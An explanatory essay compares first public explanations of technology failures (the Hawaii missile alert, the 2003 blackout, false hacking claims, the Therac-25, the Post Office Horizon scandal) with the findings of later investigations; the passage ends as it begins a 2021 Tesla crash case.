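# How accurate early explanations of technology failures are, compared with final investigations

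## From first reports to the final report

When software or an automated system fails badly, people start to explain the failure long before anyone has finished examining the evidence. Officials and company spokespeople speak within hours, and reporters and outside specialists within days. An *early explanation* is an account made public before any formal investigation has reported its conclusions. A *final report* is the concluding document of a formal investigation and includes its findings on causes. Only some failures get a final report, and it can take years. By then, people have often repaired, replaced or dismissed whatever the early explanation blamed. How well the two accounts agree therefore matters to anyone who has to act on the early one. It matters even more for failures of AI systems, because they rarely get a formal investigation.

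### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "This is not a drill." The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same alert systems.

On the day of the false missile alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) ruled out hacking and gave the cause as "human error". Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018) quoted Governor David Ige that day as saying that an employee had "pushed the wrong button" during a shift change. At a press conference covered in Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018), the agency's administrator, Vern Miyagi, added that the employee had clicked the wrong item in a computer program during a drill, then clicked through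 a prompt asking for confirmation.

Staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, gave a different account on 30 January. Wiley (2018) told the commissioners in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the supervisor of the midnight shift had decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The supervisor phoned the watch centre, pretended to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included the sentence "this is not a drill". The other warning officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later stated in writing that they had heard "this is not a drill", had not heard "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. The officer picked the live alert from a drop-down menu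 and clicked "yes" at the prompt. If the statement is true, the officer sent the alert deliberately rather than by pressing the wrong button.

The evidence that the officer believed the attack was real is weaker than later coverage suggests. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said that the staff could not fully judge whether the officer had believed the attack was real or had known about the drill and sent the alert by mistake. The officer did correctly remember a phrase that should not have been in the recording, which supports the officer's statement. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported more firmly the same day that state and federal inquiries had concluded that the officer had not clicked by accident. The FCC's final report followed in April, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018) states without qualification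 that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real". The officer told the same newspaper of being "100 percent sure", according to its article *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

All of this rests on the officer's word, and someone who had clicked by accident might have said the same. But colleagues told Bruce Oliveira, the retired brigadier general who ran the state's own inquiry, that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) records both their accounts and the officer's statement. It seems more likely that the officer mistook the drill for a real event than clicked by accident, but this is not proven.

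### Trigger and contributing causes

The two explanations require different repairs. A better menu and a clearer prompt can guard against a slip of the hand, but an officer who thinks a missile is on its way will answer "yes" to any prompt. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, said that only one officer was under the wrong impression, so a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. The state introduced a two-person rule on the day of the alert, while its officials were still talking about a wrong button. The mistaken explanation led to a good repair, but it gave nobody a reason to look at the wording of the recording.

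The *trigger* of a failure is the event that set it off, such as a faulty file or a wrong input. In Hawaii it was the officer's sending of the live alert. A *contributing cause* is a condition that let the trigger do harm. The international rules on air accidents supply a useful test for the second idea. They define a contributing factor, in the wording that the pilots' federation IFALPA's *Removal of Causes in Final Reports* reproduces, as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. (The same rules have a separate term, "causes", which covers events and conditions alike, so the split between trigger and contributing cause does not match the official one exactly.)

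Many conditions in Hawaii pass this test. Wiley gave most weight to the lack of any procedure to stop a single person from sending a missile alert by mistake. The software used the same interface and log-in for tests and live alerts, and showed the same prompt for both: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the outgoing shift only and was not in position to supervise. Oliveira added that the agency had switched to new alert software in mid-December and given staff only basic training in it. He also found that the drill checklist, which staff had practised 26 times, had no steps for withdrawing a false alert, an omission that prolonged people's fear but did not cause the alert.

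On the first day, officials explained the delay by saying that they had needed approval from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) before they could send a correction. Oliveira found that the state had the authority all along but mistakenly believed otherwise. Wiley's timeline suggests that this mistake added only a few minutes to the delay. Staff did not meet to discuss a second message until 8:27, twenty minutes after the alert. They called FEMA at 8:30, got through on the second attempt, and had agreement within 45 seconds. The larger problem was that nobody had prepared a false-alarm message, a fact Ige admitted on the first day.

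The early accounts varied in accuracy. By the second day, Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, had identified the main contributing cause when he said that Hawaii had lacked reasonable safeguards (Fortune, *FCC Chair Says Hawaii Lacked 'Reasonable Safeguards' to Prevent False Missile Alert*, 2018).

### Who explains a failure, and when

The people who explain a failure differ in what they can see and what they stand to lose. Two types of explanation in the table below are specific to software: a *status page*, where a company posts news of faults in its services online, and a *postmortem*, the company's own written analysis of a failure. A *preliminary report* is an investigator's first publication, which gives the facts gathered so far but no finding of cause.

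| Who explains | Usual timing | Evidence they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, company status pages | Hours | Alarms, symptoms, first words from staff on duty | Time to test an explanation; distance from the blame |
| Press and outside experts | Days | Witnesses, public data, whatever officials hand out | Access to logs, code and equipment |
| Company postmortem | Days to weeks | Logs, code, change records, its own staff | Independence |
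| Preliminary report | About 30 days in aviation | Facts from the scene and early recorder data | Analysis and a finding of cause |
| Final report | Often a year or more | Recorders, tests, interviews, comments from those involved | Speed |

These times are typical, but not every investigation takes as long. Oliveira finished in 16 days and the FCC in about three months, in a case where there was no wreckage to recover and the witnesses had been together in a small room. In its January presentation, the FCC also went further than an aviation preliminary report would, by naming human error and inadequate safeguards as causes.

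The first people to explain a failure may not use the available evidence, even when they are close to the event. The officer in Hawaii wrote the statement about a real attack shortly after the incident, but the agency did not pass its contents to the FCC until the last full week of January. It is unclear whether Miyagi knew of the statement when he described a wrong click.

Outside experts depend even more on what others give them. Two days after the alert, the governor's office gave reporters an image of what it believed was the screen the officer had used. News organisations around the country published it, and designers online criticised its jumbled menu. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Distributed Phony Image Of Missile Warning Screen* (2018) reports that officials then admitted the image was only an example and showed more options than the officer had had. The agency would not publish the real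 screen because it feared helping hackers. Oliveira listed poor software design among the contributors, so the designers' broad suspicion held up even though they had based it on the wrong image.

### Why aviation investigators hold back the cause

Civil aviation has the most developed rules on what investigators publish and when. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains these rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it. The sole aim of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, and ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* states explicitly that assigning blame or liability is not part of the investigators' task.

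The investigating country must send a preliminary report to ICAO and the other countries concerned within 30 days. It may keep that report confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For accidents that draw heightened public attention, Annex 13 recommends publishing a written version within the same 30 days, giving the established facts and the state of the investigation. The process also builds in 30 days, or 60 on request, for other participating countries to comment on the draft final report. The final report should be public within twelve months if possible. If it is late, the country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) summarises these provisions from the 2024 edition.

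Most investigations miss the twelve-month target. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) cites a review of 1,157 fatal accidents to larger aircraft between 1990 and 2016. Among the accidents with a public final report, investigators published it within one year for 25 per cent, within two for 65 per cent, within three for 84 per cent and within four for 94 per cent. These percentages would be lower if they included accidents whose final report never became public.

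In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates and publishes a preliminary report after roughly a month. The report contains only factual information collected on scene. NTSB's *Media Resources* says the report omits a cause because investigators have gathered only some of the facts by then, and it warns journalists against using those facts to speculate. The reasoning is sound, because a cause is a judgement about which facts mattered, and a fact found in month six can change how much a fact from week one matters. Early facts can also be wrong, and ICAO's manual tells countries to correct a preliminary report's data when the investigation shows errors.

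A second reason is that the companies and unions involved have an interest in the findings. The NTSB relies on airlines, manufacturers and unions for technical knowledge, and makes them "parties" to the investigation. *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, the NTSB's guidance for their press officers, therefore lets them state facts but not judge how those facts bear on the accident. An airline may give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection, but may not add that the aircraft had no maintenance problem relevant to the accident. A manufacturer may not insist that its equipment played no harmful part, or hint that the crew acted badly. Companies that release investigative information without permission risk exclusion from the investigation. Under such a rule, Miyagi could have said that the agency had sent a false alert during a drill, but not that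 someone had clicked the wrong item.

Investigators can still warn of a danger before they finish their work. The NTSB can issue urgent safety recommendations at any point, and Annex 13 requires investigators to recommend prompt preventive action whenever they see a need for it. Silence about the cause still has a drawback, because other people offer their own explanations. According to ICAO's manual, people usually find safety lessons more credible when they arrive promptly.

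### Why software failures seldom get an investigator

Software has no counterpart to Annex 13. US law directs the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident and major accidents in other modes of transport, and Annex 13 defines an accident by serious injury, aircraft damage or a missing aircraft. A cloud outage, a faulty update or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice usually falls outside these categories, however many people it affects. An outside body tends to investigate when the software is used in a field that already has a regulator. The Hawaii alert went out through broadcasters and mobile carriers, which the FCC regulates, so the FCC had reason and authority to investigate.

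Where no independent body investigates software failures, the company that ran the software holds the logs and code and employs most of the witnesses. Outsiders can seldom compel it to share what it knows without a lawsuit or a regulator's order. Some governments now set deadlines for companies to notify an authority of AI incidents, but notification falls well short of an independent inquiry. The public therefore gets either the company's own postmortem or no explanation. A good postmortem can trace a fault to a single line of code and the minute it went live. But the company both supplies the facts and analyzes them, and it chooses what to leave out, whereas the NTSB lets the parties to an accident supply facts but does the analysis itself.

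The cases below compare the most widely reported explanation from the first week with the concluding findings. A week gives officials and reporters time to withdraw obvious mistakes, such as the false screen image. The comparison uses the most widely reported explanation because the public and lawmakers are most likely to act on it, even when someone like Pai has offered a better one. The concluding findings come from the final report where one exists, although final reports are also open to dispute. Where there is only a postmortem, its agreement with the first week's account is weaker evidence that the account was accurate, because the same company often wrote both.

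The wrong-button account of the Hawaii alert correctly said that a person, not a hacker, had sent it. If the officer told the truth, the account was wrong about the officer's reason for sending it. It also left out most of the conditions that meant one person's error was enough to send the alert. The trigger and the contributing causes need to be judged separately, because a single accuracy rating would hide these differences.

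## Internal faults first blamed on attackers or nature

Hawaii's officials correctly ruled out hacking on the first day. After other failures, officials have blamed a hacker, a lightning strike or a fire, but investigators have then found a fault in the system itself or in how its owner ran it. Three of the six failures in the table fit this pattern only loosely. AT&T denied an attack on the day of its outage, Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack but soon disproved it themselves, and much of the public argument over the Iberian blackout was about energy policy.

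| Failure | First explanation | Later finding | Delay | Evidence that settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Canadian officials: lightning, then a fire | Lost alarms and untrimmed trees at an Ohio utility | 3 months to an interim report, under 8 to the final one | Line-fault recordings, burnt trees, phone transcripts |
| Illinois water pump, November 2011 | State intelligence centre: Russian intruders | No intrusion; a contractor had logged in on holiday | 13 days | System logs, a site visit, the contractor's account |
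| Oldsmar water plant, February 2021 | County sheriff: a hacker | Probably staff error, but unproven | 26 months | None made public in full |
| AT&T outage, February 2024 | AT&T: its own mistake, not an attack | A configuration error and weak checks | 5 months | A federal inquiry into the network change |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Critics: too much renewable energy | Many factors, mainly in voltage control | Almost 11 months | Data from grid operators and power plants |
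| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | Its engineers, internally: an attack | An oversized configuration file | About 2.5 hours | Traffic recovered once engineers replaced the file |

### The blackout of August 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. Within hours, Jim Munson, spokesman for Canada's prime minister, said that lightning had struck a power plant on the US side of the border near Niagara. Cohen reported for the Associated Press, in *Canada blames outage on fire, lightning*, that Canadian officials soon blamed a fire at the Niagara plant instead, while the defence minister said the fire was at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

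People close to the plants could check these claims immediately. Maria Smith of Pennsylvania's emergency agency said that it had direct lines to the state's five nuclear plants and that all were running at full power, with "not even a trash can fire". CBS News reported her denial and one from the New York Power Authority, which said its Niagara plant had neither stopped nor been struck by lightning. A reporter who went there found the plant running and the lights on. Fox (2003), a television weather forecaster, wrote the same day in *Phantom Lightning* that no lightning strike in upstate New York could have triggered the blackout.

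Each country also placed the origin in the other. The spokeswoman for New York's governor mentioned a possible transmission problem from Canada, CBS News reported. Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York City, told reporters that a failure in northern New York or southern Canada had spread "as far west as Ohio", according to VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster. The blackout had in fact begun in Ohio and spread in the other direction. The chief operating officer of New England's grid also thought the trouble had started on the lines between New York and Ontario. The mistake is understandable, because it may well have looked that way from the east.

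Investigators also had to consider an attack. A computer worm was a plausible cause, because Blaster had appeared three days before the blackout, and in January another worm, Slammer, had knocked out monitoring computers at an idle nuclear plant owned by FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout later began. In July the US and Canadian governments had warned energy companies that al-Qaeda might bomb power plants on the east coast, and on 18 August a media outlet published a statement in al-Qaeda's name that claimed responsibility for the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes these events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

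The task force traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy's control room, nearly two hours before the lights went out. At about 2:14 p.m. the company's alarm software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up until the software's input buffers overflowed. The operators received no further alarms, and because the system could not warn them that the alarms had failed, they assumed the grid was healthy.

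The main server failed at 2:41. A backup took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server and believed at 3:08 that they had fixed it. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again, and nobody told them until 3:42 that the alarms were dead.

By then FirstEnergy had lost three of its largest transmission lines, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41, because each had touched an overgrown tree. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 2:32 to say that one of the three had briefly cut out, but the FirstEnergy operator saw no alarm and dismissed the call. Shortly before 4:06 another major line failed, and within minutes the failures were spreading across several states and Ontario.

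The evidence about the trees is strong. Protective relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line, had recorded the electrical pattern of the first fault. The pattern matched a short circuit through a tree and indicated where on the line it had happened. A field team found a felled tree there with burn marks. The investigators also checked whether an earlier fault could have left the marks, and found no record since 2001 of a lasting outage caused by trees on any of the three lines. Summer heat did not cause the first fault, because that line was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load and would not have sagged far.

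Trees are part of nature, so the first officials were not wrong to think that nature played a role. But the task force defined causes by who had a duty to anticipate and prepare for each problem, and it concluded that FirstEnergy had failed to manage the trees. The company's trimming was within common industry practice, but the task force's specialists judged that practice inadequate too.

The evidence against a cyberattack is less direct. The task force's security group decided it did not need to analyse logs from routers, firewalls or the control system. It relied instead on interviews, phone transcripts, intelligence and a separate study of the Blaster worm. FirstEnergy analysed its own alarm failure, although the software's supplier later gave other customers steps to address the fault. The security group conceded that an attack "cannot be ruled out entirely". An attack still seems very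 unlikely, because a software fault and three contacts between power lines and trees are enough to explain the events in Ohio.

The wrong explanations were rejected within hours, but it took months to find the right one. The interim report of November 2003 still left out one of the four groups of causes in the final report, which was that FirstEnergy and its regional council had not understood how easily voltage could collapse around Cleveland and Akron. The task force first called for mandatory reliability rules with penalties. Lawmakers would have had little reason to adopt such rules if lightning or a fault in Canada had caused the blackout.

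### The Illinois water pump

On 8 November 2011, a worker at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, called a computer repairman to look into a broken pump. The repairman checked the logs of the district's SCADA system, software that monitors and controls industrial equipment. They showed a login from a Russian internet address that June, under the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system.

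Zetter (2011) reports in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* that the district told the Environmental Protection Agency about the login as a precaution. The information reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, where state police work with federal agencies. On 10 November the centre circulated a report, "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", stating that someone in Russia had turned the control system on and off until the pump burned out. The centre also treated two or three months of trouble with remote access as signs of the intrusion.

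Joe Weiss, a security consultant, obtained the report and described it to journalists. On 18 November, Krebs on Security (2011) wrote that an attack might have destroyed the pump and seemed to be part of a larger intrusion at a US software company, but also that a Homeland Security official was playing the incident down. The security expert Bruce Schneier stated as fact in *Hack Against SCADA System* that a hack had destroyed the pump, and later added a correction.

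ICS-CERT, the federal team that handles incidents in industrial control systems, first heard of the state's report on 16 November. It obtained a log file, found nothing to support the claim, and sent people to the site. They interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected logs. A week later, ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) reported that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen credentials, and had concluded that there was no malicious traffic from Russia.

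Mimlitz had been on holiday in Russia in June when someone from the water district phoned to ask for advice. He logged in at the district's request to look at some charts, and he told Zetter that he had changed nothing. When the story broke, he checked his phone records and realised that the reported Russian intrusion was his own login. Investigators had assumed that someone had stolen his password, the Associated Press (2011) reported, and none of them had called him to ask. Mimlitz attributed the trouble with remote access to changes another contractor had made to the network about a year before.

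The federal finding rules out an attack more firmly than it explains why the pump failed. ICS-CERT was still analysing the cause on 23 November. The claim that the pump wore out comes largely from Mimlitz, who told Zetter that the logs indicated an electrical or mechanical fault. He had an interest in clearing his name, but pumps do burn out, and his account of the login fits what the federal team found.

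### Four later cases

The first explanation of an incident in Oldsmar, Florida, lasted much longer. On 5 February 2021, the setting for lye, a chemical that controls the water's acidity, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million at the city's water treatment plant. A few days later, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, told a press conference that somebody had "hacked into the system" twice and taken control of the mouse, according to Fox 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*.

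In March 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, told a conference that the hack was a "non-event". He said the employee whom officials had praised for catching it had probably caused it by mistake, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). He added that the FBI had concluded after four months that there had been no attack. But the FBI told CyberScoop only that it "was not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion.

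The headline "never happened" goes further than the public evidence, because failing to confirm an attack does not disprove it. Nobody has published a full report that would settle the matter, and the FBI's Tampa office cited federal law when it declined to discuss its conclusions with Route Fifty (*Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error*, 2023). If Braithwaite is right about the four months, the FBI let the sheriff's account stand for nearly two years after rejecting it. CyOTE (2025), a case study from a US national laboratory's security programme, presents the incident as a real intrusion and analyses the attacker's techniques.

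AT&T's first explanation of its outage on 22 February 2024 was accurate. The outage lasted about 12 hours and affected more than 125 million devices. In a statement that day, quoted in PhoneArena's *Here's why the massive AT&T outage happened*, the company blamed an incorrect process in expanding its network, "not a cyberattack". The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) reached the same conclusion five months later. A passage quoted in Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February* says that AT&T made a network change with a configuration error at 2:42 a.m. and that the nationwide outage began three minutes later. The FCC also faulted AT&T for not testing the change after installing it, which the company's first statement did not mention.

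Cloudflare's network, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, failed on 18 November 2025. Its engineers first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. Computer Weekly reported that they suspected an attack because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, had gone down at the same time, and because the network kept recovering briefly before failing again.

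The first symptom turned out to be a coincidence. The fault was in a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise automated traffic. The file had doubled in size, exceeding the software's limit, and the software crashed when it tried to read it. The network recovered for short periods because Cloudflare's systems rebuilt the file every few minutes, and some versions were the right size. Cloudflare (2025) admitted the wrong guess in its postmortem. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*, the engineers took about two and a half hours to identify the file and spent part of that time investigating a suspected attack. They did not publicly give an attack as the cause, so their guess was not strictly an early explanation, but it shows that people with full access to the logs can make the same mistake.

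On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power after a cascade of failures that took about 90 seconds. The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, although the government and some experts denied that renewables had left the grid exposed (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel led by specialists from two operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel published a factual account in October 2025 and left the root causes for later.

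In its final report, published on 20 March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026) lists several interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that cut their output or disconnected. The trade publication Digital Substation interprets the report as a judgment on how operators managed voltage, not on any one technology. ENTSO-E does not name weather or sabotage among the main factors. Renewables are harder to rule out completely, because how a plant responds to rising voltage depends partly on its equipment and on the rules its owner must follow.

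### Why people look outside first

An internal fault and an outside attack can produce the same symptoms. Servers stop answering in both cases, and a sabotaged pump may look just like a worn-out one. People can also mistake an effect of the failure for its cause. During the 2003 blackout, some reported a fire at a power plant in New York City, but Bloomberg said the smoke came from the plant's automatic shutdown (PBS, 2003). Of the possible reasons for the error, misleading symptoms have the best support in these cases, because Cloudflare's engineers described exactly which ones misled them.

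Recent news may also make an attack seem more likely. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, had become public the year before the Illinois pump failed. Some reports called the pump failure America's own Stuxnet, and Weiss and other specialists had predicted such an attack for years. About five years later, amid fresh concern about Russian hackers, the Washington Post wrongly reported that Russia had broken into the US power grid. MuckRock's *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened* compares that mistake with the one in Illinois. But news does not always have this effect. Bloomberg and other US officials ruled out terrorism within hours of the August 2003 blackout, which came less than two years after the attacks of 11 September and weeks after the warning about power plants.

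Operators seldom made the false claim in these cases, although an attack or a storm makes a company look less careless than an untested change does. AT&T blamed its own process on the first day, and Cloudflare published its own mistake. The Illinois water district only passed on a report of a strange login, which a terrorism centre then called an attack, and in Oldsmar a sheriff announced the hack. Terrorism centres and sheriffs look for people who do harm, which may explain the error better than a wish to avoid blame. Self-interest fits the 2003 blackout more closely, since officials on each side of the border blamed the other side, but none of them ran the lines that had failed.

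Suspecting an attack is often sensible, because an operator that assumes every failure is a glitch could give an intruder more time. Two months after the AT&T outage, criminals stole call and text records covering about 109 million of the company's customer accounts, according to Tech.co's *The Real Reason Behind the AT&T Outage That Blocked 92M Calls*. In Illinois, the water district was right to report the login. The terrorism centre caused the harm by presenting an untested guess as an established event. Weiss himself asked Zetter why nobody had marked the report as preliminary.

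### Attacks mistaken for faults

Most of these cases are well known because they were false alarms or mistaken suspicions, so they cannot show that early explanations generally lean towards outside causes. A fair test would also include real attacks that people first blamed on faults.

Such attacks are certainly possible. Forrester's *(Likely) First Cyberintrusion Into An American Water Treatment System* recounts how a disgruntled former employee broke into the controls of a wastewater plant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and released 264,000 gallons of raw sewage. Someone who knows a system well can send it valid commands, and the result may look like a malfunction to the staff. Stuxnet is probably the best-known case in which staff may have mistaken an attack for a malfunction. It damaged the centrifuges while the control system showed normal readings, so the staff had good reason to suspect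 their own equipment. It is much less certain that they did, since accounts of what they believed rely heavily on anonymous officials.

False alarms about attacks are also easier to find than attacks mistaken for faults. Investigators respond to a reported attack by looking for an intruder, and if there was none, they may eventually publish a correction, as ICS-CERT did. But staff who mistake an attack for a glitch may replace the broken part and close the case without examining the logs. The shortage of documented attacks mistaken for faults is therefore weak evidence that such mistakes are rare.

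## Mistakes about whether a person or the machine was at fault

When no intruder or storm caused a failure, people still have to decide whether to blame the machine or the person using it. User errors and software faults can look alike, because pressing the wrong key may have the same effect as a program mishandling the right one. First explanations have erred both ways. Makers and owners of software have defended it while it was hurting people, and police and reporters have suspected software of something a driver did.

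### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

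The first of the six patients, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers said it could not.

The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, seven weeks later. The machine stopped five times and showed each time that it had delivered no dose, so the operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was standard practice. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. AECL suspected a fault in one of the three microswitches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the company admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration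 (FDA) that it could "only suspect" the cause. Yet it told hospitals that its changes had made the machine safer by at least "five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

That claim misled the next hospital. In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment, and the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who later wrote that the promised improvement had kept them from believing there had been an overdose. AECL denied an overdose, telling the hospital in writing that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

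In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a man an overdose that felt to him as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error message the operator had seen. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later it gave another man an overdose. Both men died of their injuries.

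This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated with the operator, who had treated both men and remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the overdose happened when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the overdose until Hager explained how fast to type.

### How quick typing caused an overdose

The fault was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when tasks running at the same time happen to finish in the wrong order. The Therac-25 had two modes. To treat a patient with electrons, it used a weak beam and spread it with magnets. To produce X-rays, it used a beam about 100 times as strong and put a target and a filter in its path. The turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, so safety depended on the beam and the turntable agreeing. Leveson and Turner explain how they came to disagree, using AECL's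 own description of the software:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needed electrons ("e"). The program stored her choice in a variable with two parts.
2. A data-entry routine read one part, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. During those seconds the operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen.
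4. The program should have noticed the edit. It looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and a timing routine switched that flag off at the end of its first run. The routine ran several times, because there were several magnets, so the program missed any edit after the first run.
5. A separate task read the other part of the variable, which now said "electrons", and moved the turntable to match. The beam settings were still those for X-rays.
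6. Nothing in the program compared the two. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

The beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the display reported far too little radiation when the patient had received far too much. For the first patient in Tyler, it showed 6 units out of 202. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine irradiated the patient again.

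AECL was soon preparing a repair for this fault, but a different fault caused another overdose in Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the turntable only if a counter was above zero. A setup routine added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, and the program skipped the check and fired the beam with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. Leveson and Turner report an estimated dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86.

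They think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, and an FDA official suspected the same fault as in the second Yakima accident. The microswitch explanation is therefore probably wrong, but the evidence against it is indirect, and nobody can now establish that software was at fault.

A software bug is also an incomplete explanation, because AECL had left most of the hardware protection in its older Therac-20 out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The Therac-20 had the same typing fault, but separate hardware circuits stopped the beam. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, discovered the fault in the Therac-20 only because the machine blew fuses whenever new students edited prescriptions in odd ways. An AECL quality manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented the last overdose. A circuit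 that cuts off a dangerous beam works regardless of which bug caused it. The final repair plan of July 1987 included such a circuit, and the FDA was confident that the new safeguards would prevent disasters, even though it could not promise that all the bugs were gone.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

The UK Post Office went further than AECL and accused people. From 1999 it installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and demanded repayment. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes people who went to jail, went bankrupt or lost their homes.

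Horizon produced a long series of small failures, and the Post Office at first blamed nearly all of them on sub-postmasters. The main evidence against a sub-postmaster came from the software whose accuracy was in question. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided that evidence. Many sub-postmasters later testified that the Post Office's helpline staff had told them nobody else had these problems. AECL had told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler much the same. In both cases, only the company could have seen a pattern, because each victim saw a single strange event.

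In December 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The court ruled on the system in general and did not trace every shortfall to a bug. Some may have come from miscounted cash or theft by staff. But the ruling removed the Post Office's basis for having treated the software's figures as proof.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The inquiry's summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), says the volume covers compensation and the human impact, which Williams calls "disastrous". No other volume was on the inquiry's website in July 2026. The inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025) says the rest of the report will explain who knew what about Horizon,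 and when, over more than two decades. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and calls even that "deeply unlikely". The police are waiting for the report before they recommend any charges.

Hyde writes that the computer evidence against the sub-postmasters was "known to be flawed". The unpublished part of the report should show how widely people inside the Post Office knew this. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has already conceded, in a statement on the first volume, that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

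### The Tesla in Spring, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and burned. Both men inside died. Rescuers found one in the front passenger seat, one in the back and nobody behind the wheel. Soon afterwards, Constable Mark Herman told the Wall Street Journal that "there was no one at the wheel of that vehicle", according to the Dallas Express. In the same sentence, he called the investigation preliminary and incomplete. Shepardson and Jin of Reuters report that the police statement raised questions about Tesla's driver-assistance systems and prompted widespread coverage.

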